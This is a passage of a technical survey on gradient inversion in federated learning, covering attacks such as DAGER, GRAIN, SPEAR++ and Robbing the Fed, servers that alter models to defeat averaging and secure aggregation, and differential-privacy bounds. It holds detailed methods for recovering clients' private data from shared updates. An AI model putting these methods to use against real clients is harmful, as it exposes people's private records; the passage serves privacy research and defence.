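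SOMP's scores depend on how extensively the server searches. Its score rises slightly from batches of 8 to batches of 16, where Li and Li doubled the number of partial sentences the search keeps. In a separate test on batches of 8, the same doubling raised the score from 66 to 79. Removing the last stage, which selects the sentences, lowered the scores most, especially for larger batches and longer texts.

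Li and Li report that SOMP still recovers meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. Such a batch has many times more tokens than the model has dimensions, so the model's width limits DAGER's exact test but not necessarily approximate recovery. With that many tokens, the span of one layer's gradient no longer rules out any candidates, but the full gradient still provides evidence for some sentences over others.

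### Graphs

The span test also works on other discrete data. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) applies it to graph neural networks, whose inputs are nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. The server lists every possible combination of node features, such as an atom's type and number of bonds, and keeps those whose vectors lie in the span of the first layer's gradient. It joins the remaining combinations into small neighbourhoods and tests these on later layers, much as DAGER tests longer and longer beginnings of a text. Finally, it assembles the neighbourhoods into a complete graph and checks that graph's gradient against the client's.

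This attack recovered up to 80% of graphs exactly, including their edges. It requires discrete features and fewer nodes than the layer has dimensions. Drencheva and colleagues also show that when the error signals are not independent, the test misses only the nodes whose error signals are combinations of the others', so the server can often still recover part of the graph.

### Low-rank adaptation

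Clients often lack the resources to train every weight of a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each weight matrix W and trains two matrices, A and C, so that the layer uses W + AC. A is d × r and C is r × d, where the rank r is much smaller than d. The server receives gradients only for A and C.

The gradient of A is $Z^\top E C^\top$. Its columns are still weighted sums of token embeddings, but it has only r columns. DAGER's condition therefore changes from fewer than d tokens to fewer than r. With more tokens than that, the columns span only part of the space containing the embeddings, and the test rejects tokens that were in the batch.

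Petrov and colleagues scored about 95 on batches of four Rotten Tomatoes sentences with LLaMA-3.1 8B and a LoRA rank of 256. They trained the model for three epochs before attacking it, because C normally starts at zero, which makes A's first gradient zero too. At a rank of 16, many single sentences would exceed the limit. LoRA thus protects text against the exact test much more than a larger batch does in a wide model.

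Other attacks make up for the missing information with assumptions about language or a longer search. The attack in *FedSpy-LLM* adjusts dummy embeddings within the space spanned by the gradient and penalises movement in directions that the gradient does not determine. It then restores the word order by comparing the gradients of partial sequences with that of the whole. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that the small trainable modules create new ways for data to leak. Their attack infers which tokens are present from attention patterns in the frozen layers, then assembles sentences with the help of a language model. *MineGrad* also attacks LoRA, but with a server that alters the model.

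### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. But the patches have continuous values, so the server has no vocabulary to test. *SPEAR++* points out that filtering candidates, as DAGER and GRAIN do, works only for discrete data. Kalikman and colleagues add that SPEAR doesn't directly apply to standard transformers either. They describe APRIL, a 2022 attack by Lu, Zhang and colleagues, as exact for transformers but only with a batch of one.

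APRIL also drew attention to the role of positional embeddings. Attention treats its inputs as an unordered set, so the network learns where each patch belongs from a positional embedding, a vector added to the patch's own. Without the gradients of these embeddings, an attacker may reconstruct the right patches in the wrong places, because the jumbled image has nearly the same gradient as the real one. LoRA normally freezes the positional embeddings, so the server doesn't receive their gradients.

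*Breaking the Privacy Promise* tests the case where the server does receive them. The server chooses a vision transformer with trainable positional embeddings in every layer, and the client trains these embeddings along with rank-128 LoRA matrices. Given the labels, the server then uses a generator to search for images whose gradients match the client's. The table shows mean PSNR in decibels for CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits reduced here to 64 by 64 pixels.

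| Data and gradients | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 16 | B = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with positional gradients | 25.9 | 21.0 | 13.7 | 11.8 |
| CelebA, with positional gradients | 22.4 | 17.3 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| CelebA, without | 12.5 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.6 |

For single images and batches of four, the reconstructed pictures are recognisable with the positional gradients and poor without them. On CIFAR-10, the scores without them were only 15.8 dB for one image and 12.1 dB for four. With the rank lowered to 16, the positional gradients still improved the score for single images by more than 10 dB.

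The advantage nearly disappears in larger batches, shrinking on CelebA from 10 dB for one image to just over 1 dB for 32. The server gets a separate gradient for each position, which helps it put the patches in order, but each of these gradients mixes all the images. Averaging over 16 or more images therefore protects well against this attack, although a stronger search might recover more.

*Breaking the Privacy Promise* classifies this server as honest-but-curious because the added embeddings are open to inspection and make the model slightly more accurate (97.8% on CIFAR-10, up from 97.7%). But under Geiping and colleagues' definition, an honest-but-curious server can't change the architecture to expose more data, so this server is active, even if clients have good reasons to accept the model. The results without positional gradients are a better guide to what a server could learn from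 ordinary LoRA training.

For text, the number of samples is a much weaker indicator of the risk. Sixteen documents of 500 tokens each would fit within the 8,192 dimensions of LLaMA-3.1 70B, so averaging over them wouldn't defeat DAGER's test in full training. Two of the same documents would already exceed the limit for GPT-2. A client could also exceed the limit by using longer texts, without adding any samples.

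## Local training steps, secure aggregation and servers that alter the model

Most of the attacks so far start from a single client's averaged gradient, computed on the model that an honest server sent out. In deployed systems, clients usually train for many steps before they reply, and a cryptographic protocol may let the server see only the sum of the clients' replies. Both make the training data harder to recover. But a server may also alter the model before sending it out, to make recovery easier.

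### Why a FedAvg update is not a gradient

In FedAvg, a client with n samples goes through them E times in batches of B, which takes τ = En/B steps. If $G_t$ is the averaged gradient of the batch in step t and η is the learning rate, the client returns

$$\theta_\tau-\theta_0=-\eta\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}G_t(\theta_{t-1}).$$

Only $G_1$ is a gradient of the model the server sent out. The later terms are gradients of intermediate models the server never receives.

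Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)². The gradient at the start is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, two steps take θ to 0.5 and then to 0.75. A server that divides the total change by the learning rate and the number of steps, then reverses the sign, gets −0.75. This matches neither the gradient at the start nor the gradient at the end, which is −0.25.

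If the client takes a single step and the server knows the learning rate, dividing the model update by that rate gives the exact gradient. With many steps, the server can instead simulate the client's whole training run on dummy data and adjust the data until the simulated update matches the real one. It must know or guess the number of samples, the batch size, the learning rate and any refinements such as momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

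### The case that the threat is small

Wang, Hugh and Li argue in *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023) that gradient inversion poses only a limited threat to production systems. They object that earlier experiments used one local step, untrained networks and information that a real server wouldn't have.

They first ran the attack of Zhu and colleagues on single CIFAR-10 images, from three random starting points each. The result depended heavily on the network's initial weights. The code published with several attacks draws weights and biases from the range −0.5 to 0.5, while PyTorch, a standard software library, uses a narrower range by default. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, PyTorch's range is about −0.03 to 0.03. With the wide range, the attack worked from some starting points. With PyTorch's default, the images were very noisy, and with a trained network they were hardly recognisable.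 (The abstract names a narrow distribution as the one that helps the attacker, but the experiments show the reverse.)

A longer version, *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), covers more attacks and networks. On LeNet, Wang and colleagues made conditions as easy as they could for the attacker, using one client, the first training round, initial weights drawn from a wide distribution and plain gradient descent. Geiping and colleagues' attack still recovered only one image from a batch of 16. Two local steps with one image each were enough to make the reconstructed colours less distinct.

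When batch normalisation worked as it does in real training, the same attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets and fragments from trained ones, such as a red round object or a four-legged animal. It failed on a vision transformer even for a single image.

Extra local training may not always help the client. In one case, where a client's whole dataset fitted into one batch, more passes over it seemed to increase the leak, especially in ResNet-152. Each pass adds another gradient of the same images, so the update may give the attacker more information.

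These experiments are good evidence about two gradient-matching attacks, from 2019 and 2020, on convolutional networks and a transformer, but weaker evidence about production systems in general. Wang and colleagues write that realistic batches are "many magnitudes greater than 16", yet they used batches of 32 in their own simulation of production training. They also didn't test an attack that Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues designed for FedAvg in 2022, or any of the exact attacks on fully connected layers.

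### Exact recovery after many local steps

The exact attacks have an advantage over gradient matching here, because local training changes the error signals but not the inputs. Let $\delta_i^{(t)}$ be the column of sample i's error signals in the first layer at step t, or zero if the sample isn't in that step's batch. With plain gradient descent, the change in the layer's weights is

$$W_\tau-W_0=-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\delta_i^{(t)}\Big)x_i^{\top}.$$

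The weight change is still a matrix of error signals times a matrix of samples, except that each error signal is now a total over all steps. If neuron 2 responds only to (2, 1), with an error signal of 0.4 in one step and 0.3 in another, its weight change is proportional to 0.7 · (2, 1) and its bias change to 0.7, so their ratio is still (2, 1).

Momentum preserves this structure because it only reuses earlier gradients. Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent, would break the structure because it rescales each weight's gradient separately.

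SPEAR++ also relies on zeros in the error signals. A neuron's total error signal for a sample is zero if the neuron stays inactive for that sample throughout local training, so the attack should still work as long as few neurons switch on or off. *SPEAR++* reports two tests on CIFAR-10 with an honest-but-curious server, fully connected ReLU networks and a learning rate of 0.01. It doesn't specify how the weights were initialised.

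In the larger test, each client trained on 150 images for 75 steps (15 passes in batches of 30), and the layers had 4,000 neurons. The attack succeeded on 92% of clients' datasets. Success meant a mean PSNR above 25 dB, the level at which a typical pixel is off by about 6% of the brightness range. This threshold is looser than the 90 dB used for single gradients, but the mean PSNR was still 64 dB, compared with 121 dB for a single gradient of 150 images. In the smaller test, with 20 images, 12 steps and 200 neurons, the success rate was 75%.

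The number of steps is close to what Wang and colleagues consider realistic. In their simulation of production training, each client took about 80 steps at the same learning rate. Their setup differs mainly in the type of network and the amount of data, with 500 images per client. In FedAvg, the success of an exact attack depends on the client's total number of samples n rather than the batch size B, because every sample contributes to the sum. With 4,000 neurons, SPEAR++ already failed on some batches of 210. Local training therefore protects a client that trains a fully connected network mainly by bringing more samples into the update. It gives much less protection to a client with only 150 samples.

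Active servers have also reconstructed images under FedAvg, though in tests with little local training. *Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the combined updates of several clients with 512 CIFAR-10 images in total, and recovered 71% of the images with one local step and 64% with five. *ARES* ran a smaller test on photographs of skin lesions, with eight images in each local batch. Its attack divided the update by the learning rate and the number of passes, and still produced better images than an earlier attack of the same kind.

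### Secure aggregation as a larger batch

Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. In the version that Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If two clients have the values 5 and 7 and agree on 100, they send 105 and −93. The server learns nothing from either number alone, but they add up to 12, the sum of the original values.

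If ten clients each compute an averaged gradient from 32 samples, the sum of their gradients divided by ten is exactly the averaged gradient of a batch of 320. The server therefore has a single averaged gradient for a batch containing all the clients' samples. Shi and colleagues confirmed that the number of clients matters little when the total number of samples is fixed. Their attack recovered between 75% and 80% of 300 images whether 5 clients or 30 had supplied them.

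This often pushes the batch past the size that an honest-but-curious server's attacks can handle. *ARES* compares four gradient-matching attacks on five image datasets. The best averaged 15 to 22 dB with batches of 32, depending on the dataset, but none produced a meaningful image with batches of 256. Shi and colleagues list no honest-but-curious attack that goes beyond about 50 images, although their list leaves out several of the exact attacks.

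The subtraction cascade shows that a server can recover fewer examples exactly but still recover some. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested an honest-but-curious server with 1,000 neurons and a combined batch of 1,024. It recovered on average about 41 house numbers from SVHN, 28 CIFAR-10 images, 20 HARUS records and 7 ImageNet photographs. It recovered no handwritten digits and almost no clothing images.

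Secure aggregation and local training also reinforce each other. If ten clients each train on 500 CIFAR-10 images, their summed update covers 5,000 images. Each image has only 3,072 values, which limits the rank of the first layer's weight update to 3,072. SPEAR++ therefore can't separate the images, however wide the layer is.

Other attacks have higher limits. The Cocktail Party Attack recovered recognisable images from batches of up to 1,024. DAGER, the exact attack on text, is limited by the number of tokens. Ten clients with ten 30-token texts each contribute 3,000 tokens, which is still below the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B. Summing over ten clients would not be enough to prevent reconstruction in these cases.

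The protocol also hides which client a recovered sample came from. Shi and colleagues call this "privacy by shuffling". It protects anonymous records better than it protects a photograph of a face or a message that contains a name.

All of this assumes that every client receives the same model. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation* (2022) that a server can send most clients a model whose relevant gradients are all zero. Only the victim then contributes to that part of the sum, so the server receives the victim's gradient as if secure aggregation weren't in use. A variant in *ARES* gives each client a different set of working filters, which keeps the clients' gradients separate. With ten clients and 640 images in total, the reconstructions had a mean PSNR of 52 dB. Clients could block both attacks by checking that they had all received the same parameters,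 but that wouldn't stop a server that sends everyone the same altered model.

### How an altered model undoes averaging

An active server can choose parameters so that each neuron responds to very few samples, which leaves little to average there. It can also make one sample's gradient much larger than the others. If one gradient in a batch of 128 is 10,000 times as large as each of the rest, the other 127 together contribute about 1% of the sum.

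Boenisch and colleagues took the first approach in 2021. They made each neuron's negative weights slightly stronger than its positive ones, so that most inputs left the neuron inactive. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, this exposed about half of a batch of 100 when the layer had 1,000 neurons. Unaltered networks exposed a fifth to a quarter of such image batches. If the network begins with convolutional layers, the server can set these to pass the image through unchanged. *ARES* points out that this works only for inputs without negative values, because the ReLUs set negative values to zero.

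In *Robbing the Fed* (2022), Fowl, Geiping and colleagues put an extra layer at the front of the network. All its neurons measure the same property of an image, such as brightness, but each has a different threshold. Two neurons with neighbouring thresholds respond to the same samples, except those whose value falls between the two. If there is only one such sample, subtracting one neuron's gradients from the other's isolates it.

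This avoids the convex-hull limit on isolation, because two parallel boundaries can enclose a sample that lies between others. The remaining problem is that several samples may fall into the same gap. If there are k equally likely gaps, the chance that a given sample has one to itself is

$$\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{B-1}.$$

That is about 37% when there are as many gaps as samples and 78% when there are four times as many gaps. This server can therefore compensate for a larger batch by using more neurons.

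In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues changed only the model's last layer, so that samples of one chosen class produced much larger gradients than all others. If the batch contains a single sample of that class, its gradient dominates the average, and the server can reconstruct the sample by gradient matching as if it were alone in the batch.

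Wang and colleagues tested this attack on a ResNet-18 with batches of 128 CIFAR-100 images. On a trained network, it worked very well when only one image belonged to the chosen class. It failed without the altered parameters, so the alteration defeated the averaging. When two images shared the class, the server needed a more elaborate version of the attack with additional rounds, and recovered only some fish-like patterns. The attack failed in every case on a vision transformer.

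Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks work only in highly unrealistic scenarios, partly because this one requires a single local training step and partly because batches often contain several images of the same class. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because in a random batch of 128 images from 100 equally common classes, about 36 images are the only ones of their class. A client whose data come from only a few classes would have fewer such images or none.

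### Recent attacks by active servers

Newer attacks change only the model's parameters, not its architecture. Their criteria for recovery differ, so the results below are not directly comparable.

| Attack | Rounds | Result | What the server relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | 1 | All of 512 HARUS records; 81% of 400 CIFAR-100 images | One batch of similar data |
| Diana and colleagues | 11 | All of 2,048 income records | The same records in every round |
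| Shi and colleagues | 1 | 71% of 512 CIFAR-10 images, approximately | A few hundred similar images or more |
| *ARES* | 1 | Mean of 37 dB for 256 CIFAR-10 images | Data that can be compressed |

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi alter the model's biases to prolong their subtraction cascade, which helps most with the data that averaging had protected best. For batches of 400, the altered biases raised the share of samples recovered from 0.1% to 99.7% on handwritten letters and from 1% to 99% on clothing. To set the biases this well, the server needs one batch of similar data. A version that works without such data recovered 98% of 300 ImageNet photographs but only 11% of 300 HARUS records, because it assumes that the inputs are distributed roughly like pixel values. Both versions require FedSGD, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave FedAvg to future work.

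Diana and colleagues' attacks use several rounds. As in *Robbing the Fed*, the neurons in the attacked layer have parallel boundaries that cut the data into slices. In the next round, the server moves the boundaries to divide the slices that still contain data, much like a binary search. The first version, from 2025, recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet images in ten rounds. But it couldn't detect whether a slice held one sample or several, so it had to keep cutting until the slices were narrower than a preset width.

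The version that Diana and colleagues published in April 2026 can detect when a slice holds a single record. Between rounds, the server redraws the weights of the last layer, which changes the error signals. A slice with one record still gives a multiple of that record, whereas a slice with two gives a mixture whose proportions change. The server can therefore test whether a slice's result from one round is a combination of the results from its smaller slices in the next. If it is, the server has separated all the records in that slice and can stop dividing it.

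With 1,000 neurons, this version recovered all 2,048 income records in 11 rounds and produced no false ones. The earlier version took 20 rounds, even when the researchers supplied the spacing between records. The new version can also recover a numerical target, such as the income the model is learning to predict. It assumes the client uses its whole dataset for every gradient, because drawing a new random batch each round would invalidate the comparison between rounds.

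Shi and colleagues attack the fully connected layers near the end of a convolutional network. The server first trains a decoder, a network that turns features back into images, on a separate set of pictures. It then sets the parameters so that the fully connected layers separate the features of different samples, and runs the decoder on each sample's features. On CIFAR-10, with 1,024 neurons, the attack recovered 93% of images from a combined batch of 64, 85% from 256 and 48% from 1,024.

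These rates are fairly close to the 94%, 78% and 37% that the formula for gaps predicts with 1,024 equally likely gaps. The measured rates may be higher for large batches because Shi and colleagues count any image above 18 dB as recovered, and a mixture of similar images could sometimes pass that test.

The decoder doesn't need much training data. In a test with AlexNet and batches of 256, cutting the decoder's training set from 50,000 images to 500 lowered the share of images recovered only from 73% to 69%. The kind of image matters more. A decoder trained on monarch butterflies recovered 79% of a batch of sulphur butterflies but only 47% of a batch of frogs.

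*ARES* replaces the decoder with the assumption that the data can be described by a short list of non-zero numbers after a suitable transformation, as photographs, sound and text often can. Once the server has separated the samples' features, it searches for the shortest such description that would produce them. For batches of 32 and 64 CIFAR-10 images, the mean PSNR was above 90 dB, so most reconstructions must have been almost perfect.

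The mean of 37 dB for 256 images could include many failures, since it would be the same if 30% of the images were at 100 dB and the rest at an unreadable 10 dB. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The paper converts a bound of 0.25 on the mean squared error into at least 54 dB, which is correct only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. But the attack assumes inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1, for which an error of 0.25 is large.

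### Could a client notice?

Software that checks a network's architecture would reject an extra layer at the front. Altered parameters are harder to notice, but some follow an obvious pattern. The attacks in *ARES* and by Diana and colleagues give all neurons in the attacked layer the same weights, which neither random initialisation nor ordinary training would produce. The method of Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi can keep ordinary random weights and change only the biases, so a client would have to inspect the parameters more closely.

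Shi and colleagues suggest attacking in the first round, when a client has no earlier model for comparison and initial parameters could have almost any pattern. They also found that the attack did no lasting damage to training. Final accuracy was 73.0% without an attack, 73.5% after one attacked round and 73.0% after five, so a client wouldn't notice the attack from the finished model's performance. These results are little evidence of whether a client could detect it by inspecting the parameters before training.

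A client can also check the received model by running it on its own data. If hundreds of neurons each respond to only a handful of its samples, the update will expose those samples, whether or not the server intended it. This check is more direct than looking for suspicious weights, but Diana and colleagues assume that clients trust the server and train without any checks.

Whether an active server is a realistic threat also depends on who writes the client's software. A company that runs the server and supplies the phone app could have the app upload the data directly, so it would not need gradient inversion. The threat is more plausible when clients run software that they or someone else has audited, or when an intruder controls the server but not the app. *ARES* mentions a temporary breach of this kind, for which a one-round attack would be enough.

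Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that a phone may take part in training only once, which rules out attacks that query the same client repeatedly. Organisations such as hospitals and banks take part throughout training. They may also use the same table of records in every round, which the attack by Diana and colleagues requires. There may be too few of them for secure aggregation to create a very large batch. But they are more likely than phone owners to have staff who can inspect a model before training it on their data.

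## When averaging does prevent recovery, and what a guarantee requires

A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work on one batch. For fully connected ReLU networks, Pan and colleagues prove that infinitely many other batches have exactly the same averaged gradient as the real one when the first layer has fewer neurons than the input has values (m < d), the batch has more samples than that layer has neurons (B > m), and no sample has an exclusive neuron there. A server with only the gradient and the model then can't determine which batch is real, however much computing power it has.

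### Different batches with the same gradient

The proof changes the samples without changing anything the network computes from them. Because m < d, there is a direction v for which Wv = 0. Adding a multiple of v to a sample doesn't change the input to any first-layer neuron, so the predictions, the error signals and the gradients of all later layers also stay the same.

Only the first layer's weight gradient could still change, because it contains the samples themselves. If sample i moves by $c_i v$ and $\delta_i$ is its column of first-layer error signals, this gradient stays the same when

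$$\sum_{i=1}^{B} c_i\,\delta_i = 0.$$

These are m equations for B unknowns. When B > m, they always have a solution in which some samples move, and every multiple of that solution also works.

Suppose the first layer consists only of neuron 1 from the running example, with weights (1, 0.5). Moving a sample along v = (1, −2) leaves the neuron's input unchanged. The error signals of (2, 1) and (0, 3) are 0.5 and −0.25, so moving the samples by 0.5v and v changes their gradients by amounts that cancel in the average. The resulting batch, (2.5, 0) and (1, 1), still gives inputs of 2.5 and 1.5 and an averaged weight gradient of (0.5, −0.125). Unlike the earlier impostor batches, it also has the same error signals as the real batch.

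The changes can be large. Pan and colleagues calculated how much a pixel's value could change if all values had to stay between −1 and 1. With ten neurons in the first layer, it could change by up to 0.5, a quarter of the range. With seven neurons and eight medical images, they constructed a second batch in which almost every image was unrecognisable, although its gradient matched the real batch's to within 10⁻⁸.

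If m < d and B > m, there are other batches with the same gradient. But if a neuron is exclusive to sample i, meaning that no other sample activates it, its equation forces $c_i$ to be zero, so sample i is the same in all these batches. Samples that the subtraction cascade reaches later are fixed for the same reason. So the cascade can recover some samples exactly from a batch larger than the layer, even though the gradient doesn't determine the whole batch.

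A lack of exclusive neurons does not by itself prevent recovery. *SPEAR* shows that a server can normally recover a whole batch without them when the batch is much smaller than the layer. Pan and colleagues had left these cases open, although they did perturb batches of eight portraits until no exclusive neurons remained. This lowered the PSNR of Geiping and colleagues' attack only from 11.6 to 10.5 dB.

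The theorem also leaves some information exposed, because all the batches it constructs have the same labels, predictions and m first-layer inputs for each sample. It assumes that the server knows nothing about the data, but if the samples are photographs, many of the alternatives look like noise, and the server can discard them.

### A narrow first layer as a defence

First layers are usually wider than the batch, so Pan and colleagues suggest adding a narrow layer without a ReLU. Every sample then activates every neuron in that layer, so none is exclusive to a single sample. If the layer has seven neurons, the theorem applies to any batch of eight or more samples.

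The test used 100 batches of RetinaMNIST images and the attack of Geiping and colleagues. Inserting a seven-neuron layer with a ReLU hardly changed the result. Removing the ReLU lowered the PSNR of the reconstructions by about 20%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the trained model. Adding noise to the gradients worked slightly better, and combining the noise with the layer without a ReLU worked best.

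The experiment is weak evidence about the defence because the images were unreadable even without it, with all scores roughly between 5 and 9 dB. A 20% drop from 8 dB is 1.6 dB, so the squared error rose by about 45%. A better test would start from an attack that succeeds on the undefended network, as Pan and colleagues' own attack does on many batches. The theorem is the stronger reason to expect protection. The defence may also reduce accuracy more on harder tasks, because the network must predict from seven numbers per input.

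### Why attacks fail

An attack can fail because many batches fit the gradient, because finding the right batch takes too much computation, or because the attacks tried so far aren't good enough. These obstacles protect a client for very different lengths of time, though people often treat them as one.

If many batches fit the gradient, better algorithms and faster computers don't help the server identify the real one. Examples are the narrow first layer and the network with a linear activation and a single output. This protection lasts as long as the server has no other information that rules out the alternatives.

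A computational obstacle can disappear when someone finds a better algorithm. *SPEAR*'s random search was too slow for large batches, and the paper suggested that large combined batches might protect clients by making reconstruction intractable. The next year, *SPEAR++* recovered batches of 150. The underlying problem, dictionary learning, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but ordinary batches are often much easier to recover than the worst cases.

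The failure of current attacks is the weakest form of protection. Gradient matching often gets stuck on deep convolutional networks, but the gradient may still contain the images. Withholding the batch-normalisation statistics weakened one such attack, but a later attack estimated them from the client's update.

### An attacker who knows the other samples

Even when many batches fit the gradient, a server with a little outside knowledge can identify the right one. In the defence with seven neurons and eight samples, suppose the server knows one of the samples. That sample is fixed, so its $c_i$ is zero. The other seven unknowns must satisfy seven equations, whose only solution is normally zero, so knowing one sample rules out all the alternatives that the theorem constructs.

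A server that knows all the samples but one, with their labels, can remove the effect of averaging in any network where G is the mean of separate gradients. It computes the known samples' gradients in its own copy of the model and subtracts them:

$$B\,G-\sum_{i=1}^{B-1}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_B,y_B;\theta).$$

The result is the gradient of a single sample. If the first layer is fully connected and has biases, one division then recovers the sample exactly. Batch size matters only when it is so large that rounding errors obscure the last sample. If the server has only two candidates for the missing sample, it can compute the batch gradient with each one and see which matches.

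Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study this attacker in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. They call it unrealistic but use it because a defence that stops it also stops attackers who know less. A milder version could arise when a client adds a few private records to a public dataset, or when the server controls most of the participants in a secure aggregation. A server that knows 100 of the 128 samples in a batch is effectively attacking a batch of 28.

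No batch size can therefore guarantee privacy against every attacker. A general guarantee requires randomness, because without it the attacker can always compute the averaged gradient that each candidate would have produced.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one sample can change the probability of any result. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ by one sample and every set S of possible outputs,

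$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here δ is a small probability, such as 0.00001, not an error signal. Apart from δ, adding or removing a sample can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1, and at most about 22,000 times as likely when ε = 10. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use a common classification in which ε up to 1 is strong, up to 10 is reasonable and anything above is weak. They note that the two weaker categories rest on common practice and on tests with known attacks.

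Plain averaging doesn't meet this definition for any finite ε, because if two batches have different average gradients, the result that one batch always produces has zero probability under the other.

The standard way to train a network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. It first clips each sample's gradient $g_i$, shrinking it to length C if it is longer. It then adds Gaussian noise to the sum before dividing by the batch size:

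$$\tilde G=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left\{1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right\}+\sigma C\,\xi\right).$$

Each entry of ξ is an independent standard normal number, and σ is the noise multiplier. To protect the data from the server, the client has to do the clipping and add the noise before sending the gradient.

After clipping, adding or removing one sample moves the average by at most C/B. With C = 2, that is 0.1 for a batch of 20 and 0.0001 for a batch of 20,000. But the noise in each entry of the average has a standard deviation of σC/B, so it shrinks at the same rate and stays at σ times the largest effect a sample can have.

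A larger batch therefore makes the noise less harmful to training, but doesn't replace it. In the networks that *SPEAR* attacked, a typical entry of the first layer's gradient was about 0.0001. With σ = 1 and C = 2, the noise would be 1,000 times as large as that entry for a batch of 20, but about the same size for a batch of 20,000.

The guarantee also depends on how often a sample is included in a batch. If every sample is in every batch, then with σ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is about 4.4 for one step and about 92 for 100 steps together. DP-SGD usually draws each batch at random, so an attacker who can't see the draw doesn't know whether a given sample was included. Bourne and Allison bound how much information about a sample leaks in each step. With σ = 1, the bound is 0.72 bits if the sample is always included, but only about 0.0001 bits if it has a 1 in 100 chance of being included. So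 at a fixed noise multiplier, a larger batch from the same dataset weakens the guarantee for each step.

The guarantee also holds against active servers, as long as the client does the clipping and adds the noise itself. If the server alters the model to make one sample's gradient far larger than the others, clipping cuts it back to length C. Ordinary batch normalisation doesn't fit this scheme, because it makes each sample's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. The guarantee covers one sample at a time, so a patient with ten similar scans in the data gets much weaker protection. An ε of 1 for each scan allows an ε of 10 for all ten together.

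### Attacks on noisy gradients

Clipping alone does not protect against the exact attacks. It multiplies a sample's whole gradient by one number, which is equivalent to rescaling its error signals. *SPEAR* reports a mean PSNR of about 118 dB on clipped gradients from batches of 20 Tiny-ImageNet images, whatever the clipping bound. With noise of 0.0001 per entry, the PSNR fell to about 29 dB, roughly what the attack of Geiping and colleagues achieved without noise.

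*SPEAR++* reports two similar tests with a clipping bound of 2. The last three rows of the table convert the noise into a guarantee for one gradient, assuming every sample takes part and the noise was added to the average. If the noise was added to the sum, the guarantee is even weaker.

| | B = 20 | B = 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 200 | 4,000 |
| Noise per entry | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
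| Mean PSNR | 31.9 dB | 55.5 dB |
| Batches above 25 dB | 75% | 88% |
| Largest effect of one sample (C/B) | 0.1 | 0.013 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.001 | 0.000075 |
| ε for δ = 0.00001 | about 500,000 | about 90 million |

These noise levels give no meaningful guarantee. For the batch of 20, Bourne and Allison's bound would allow a leak of about 720,000 bits, while an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image is only 24,576 bits. Reaching σ = 1 would take 1,000 times as much noise for the batch of 20 and about 13,000 times as much for the batch of 150.

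Both papers describe their attacks as robust to DP-SGD noise. The attacks tolerate noise about as large as a typical gradient entry for the batch of 20, and a tenth of that for the batch of 150. These results are a good reason not to rely on a little noise, but they don't show that the attacks can defeat differential privacy at the usual settings. *SPEAR* also suggests that enough noise to stop the attack would probably impede training. That is plausible for a batch of 20, where the noise for σ = 1 would be far larger than the gradient entries, but less plausible for a batch of thousands.

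### How much noise prevents reconstruction

Reconstructing a sample is harder than detecting its presence, so less noise may be enough to prevent it. Balle and colleagues give a formal version of this idea. Suppose an attacker who hasn't seen the output can guess the sample closely enough with probability κ. If δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy implies that seeing the output raises the chance of success to at most

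$$e^{\varepsilon}\,\kappa.$$

If a record consists of d independent yes-or-no answers, with yes and no equally likely, then κ is $2^{-d}$. The bound stays small as long as ε is well below 0.69d, or about 2,100 for 3,072 answers. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions on what the attacker already knows, ε can grow with d as long as it grows more slowly than d. In their experiments on fully trained image classifiers, their best reconstruction attack failed even when ε was much too large to hide whether an image was in the training data.

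A large ε gives little protection to a secret with few possible values. If the attacker knows everything about a patient except which of ten equally likely diagnoses they have, κ is 0.1, and the bound is useless once ε exceeds 2.3. Photographs are between these extremes because neighbouring pixels are similar, so an attacker can guess some from others.

*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Balle and Mahloujifar, 2023) later tightened these bounds for DP-SGD specifically. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) extended them to several kinds of attack with a single analysis that applies to any differentially private procedure.

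Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, instead bound the mean squared error of the reconstruction. Their bounds apply only to unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions would equal the true data if averaged over the noise. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers are unlikely to be unbiased, because they use assumptions, such as that images are smooth.

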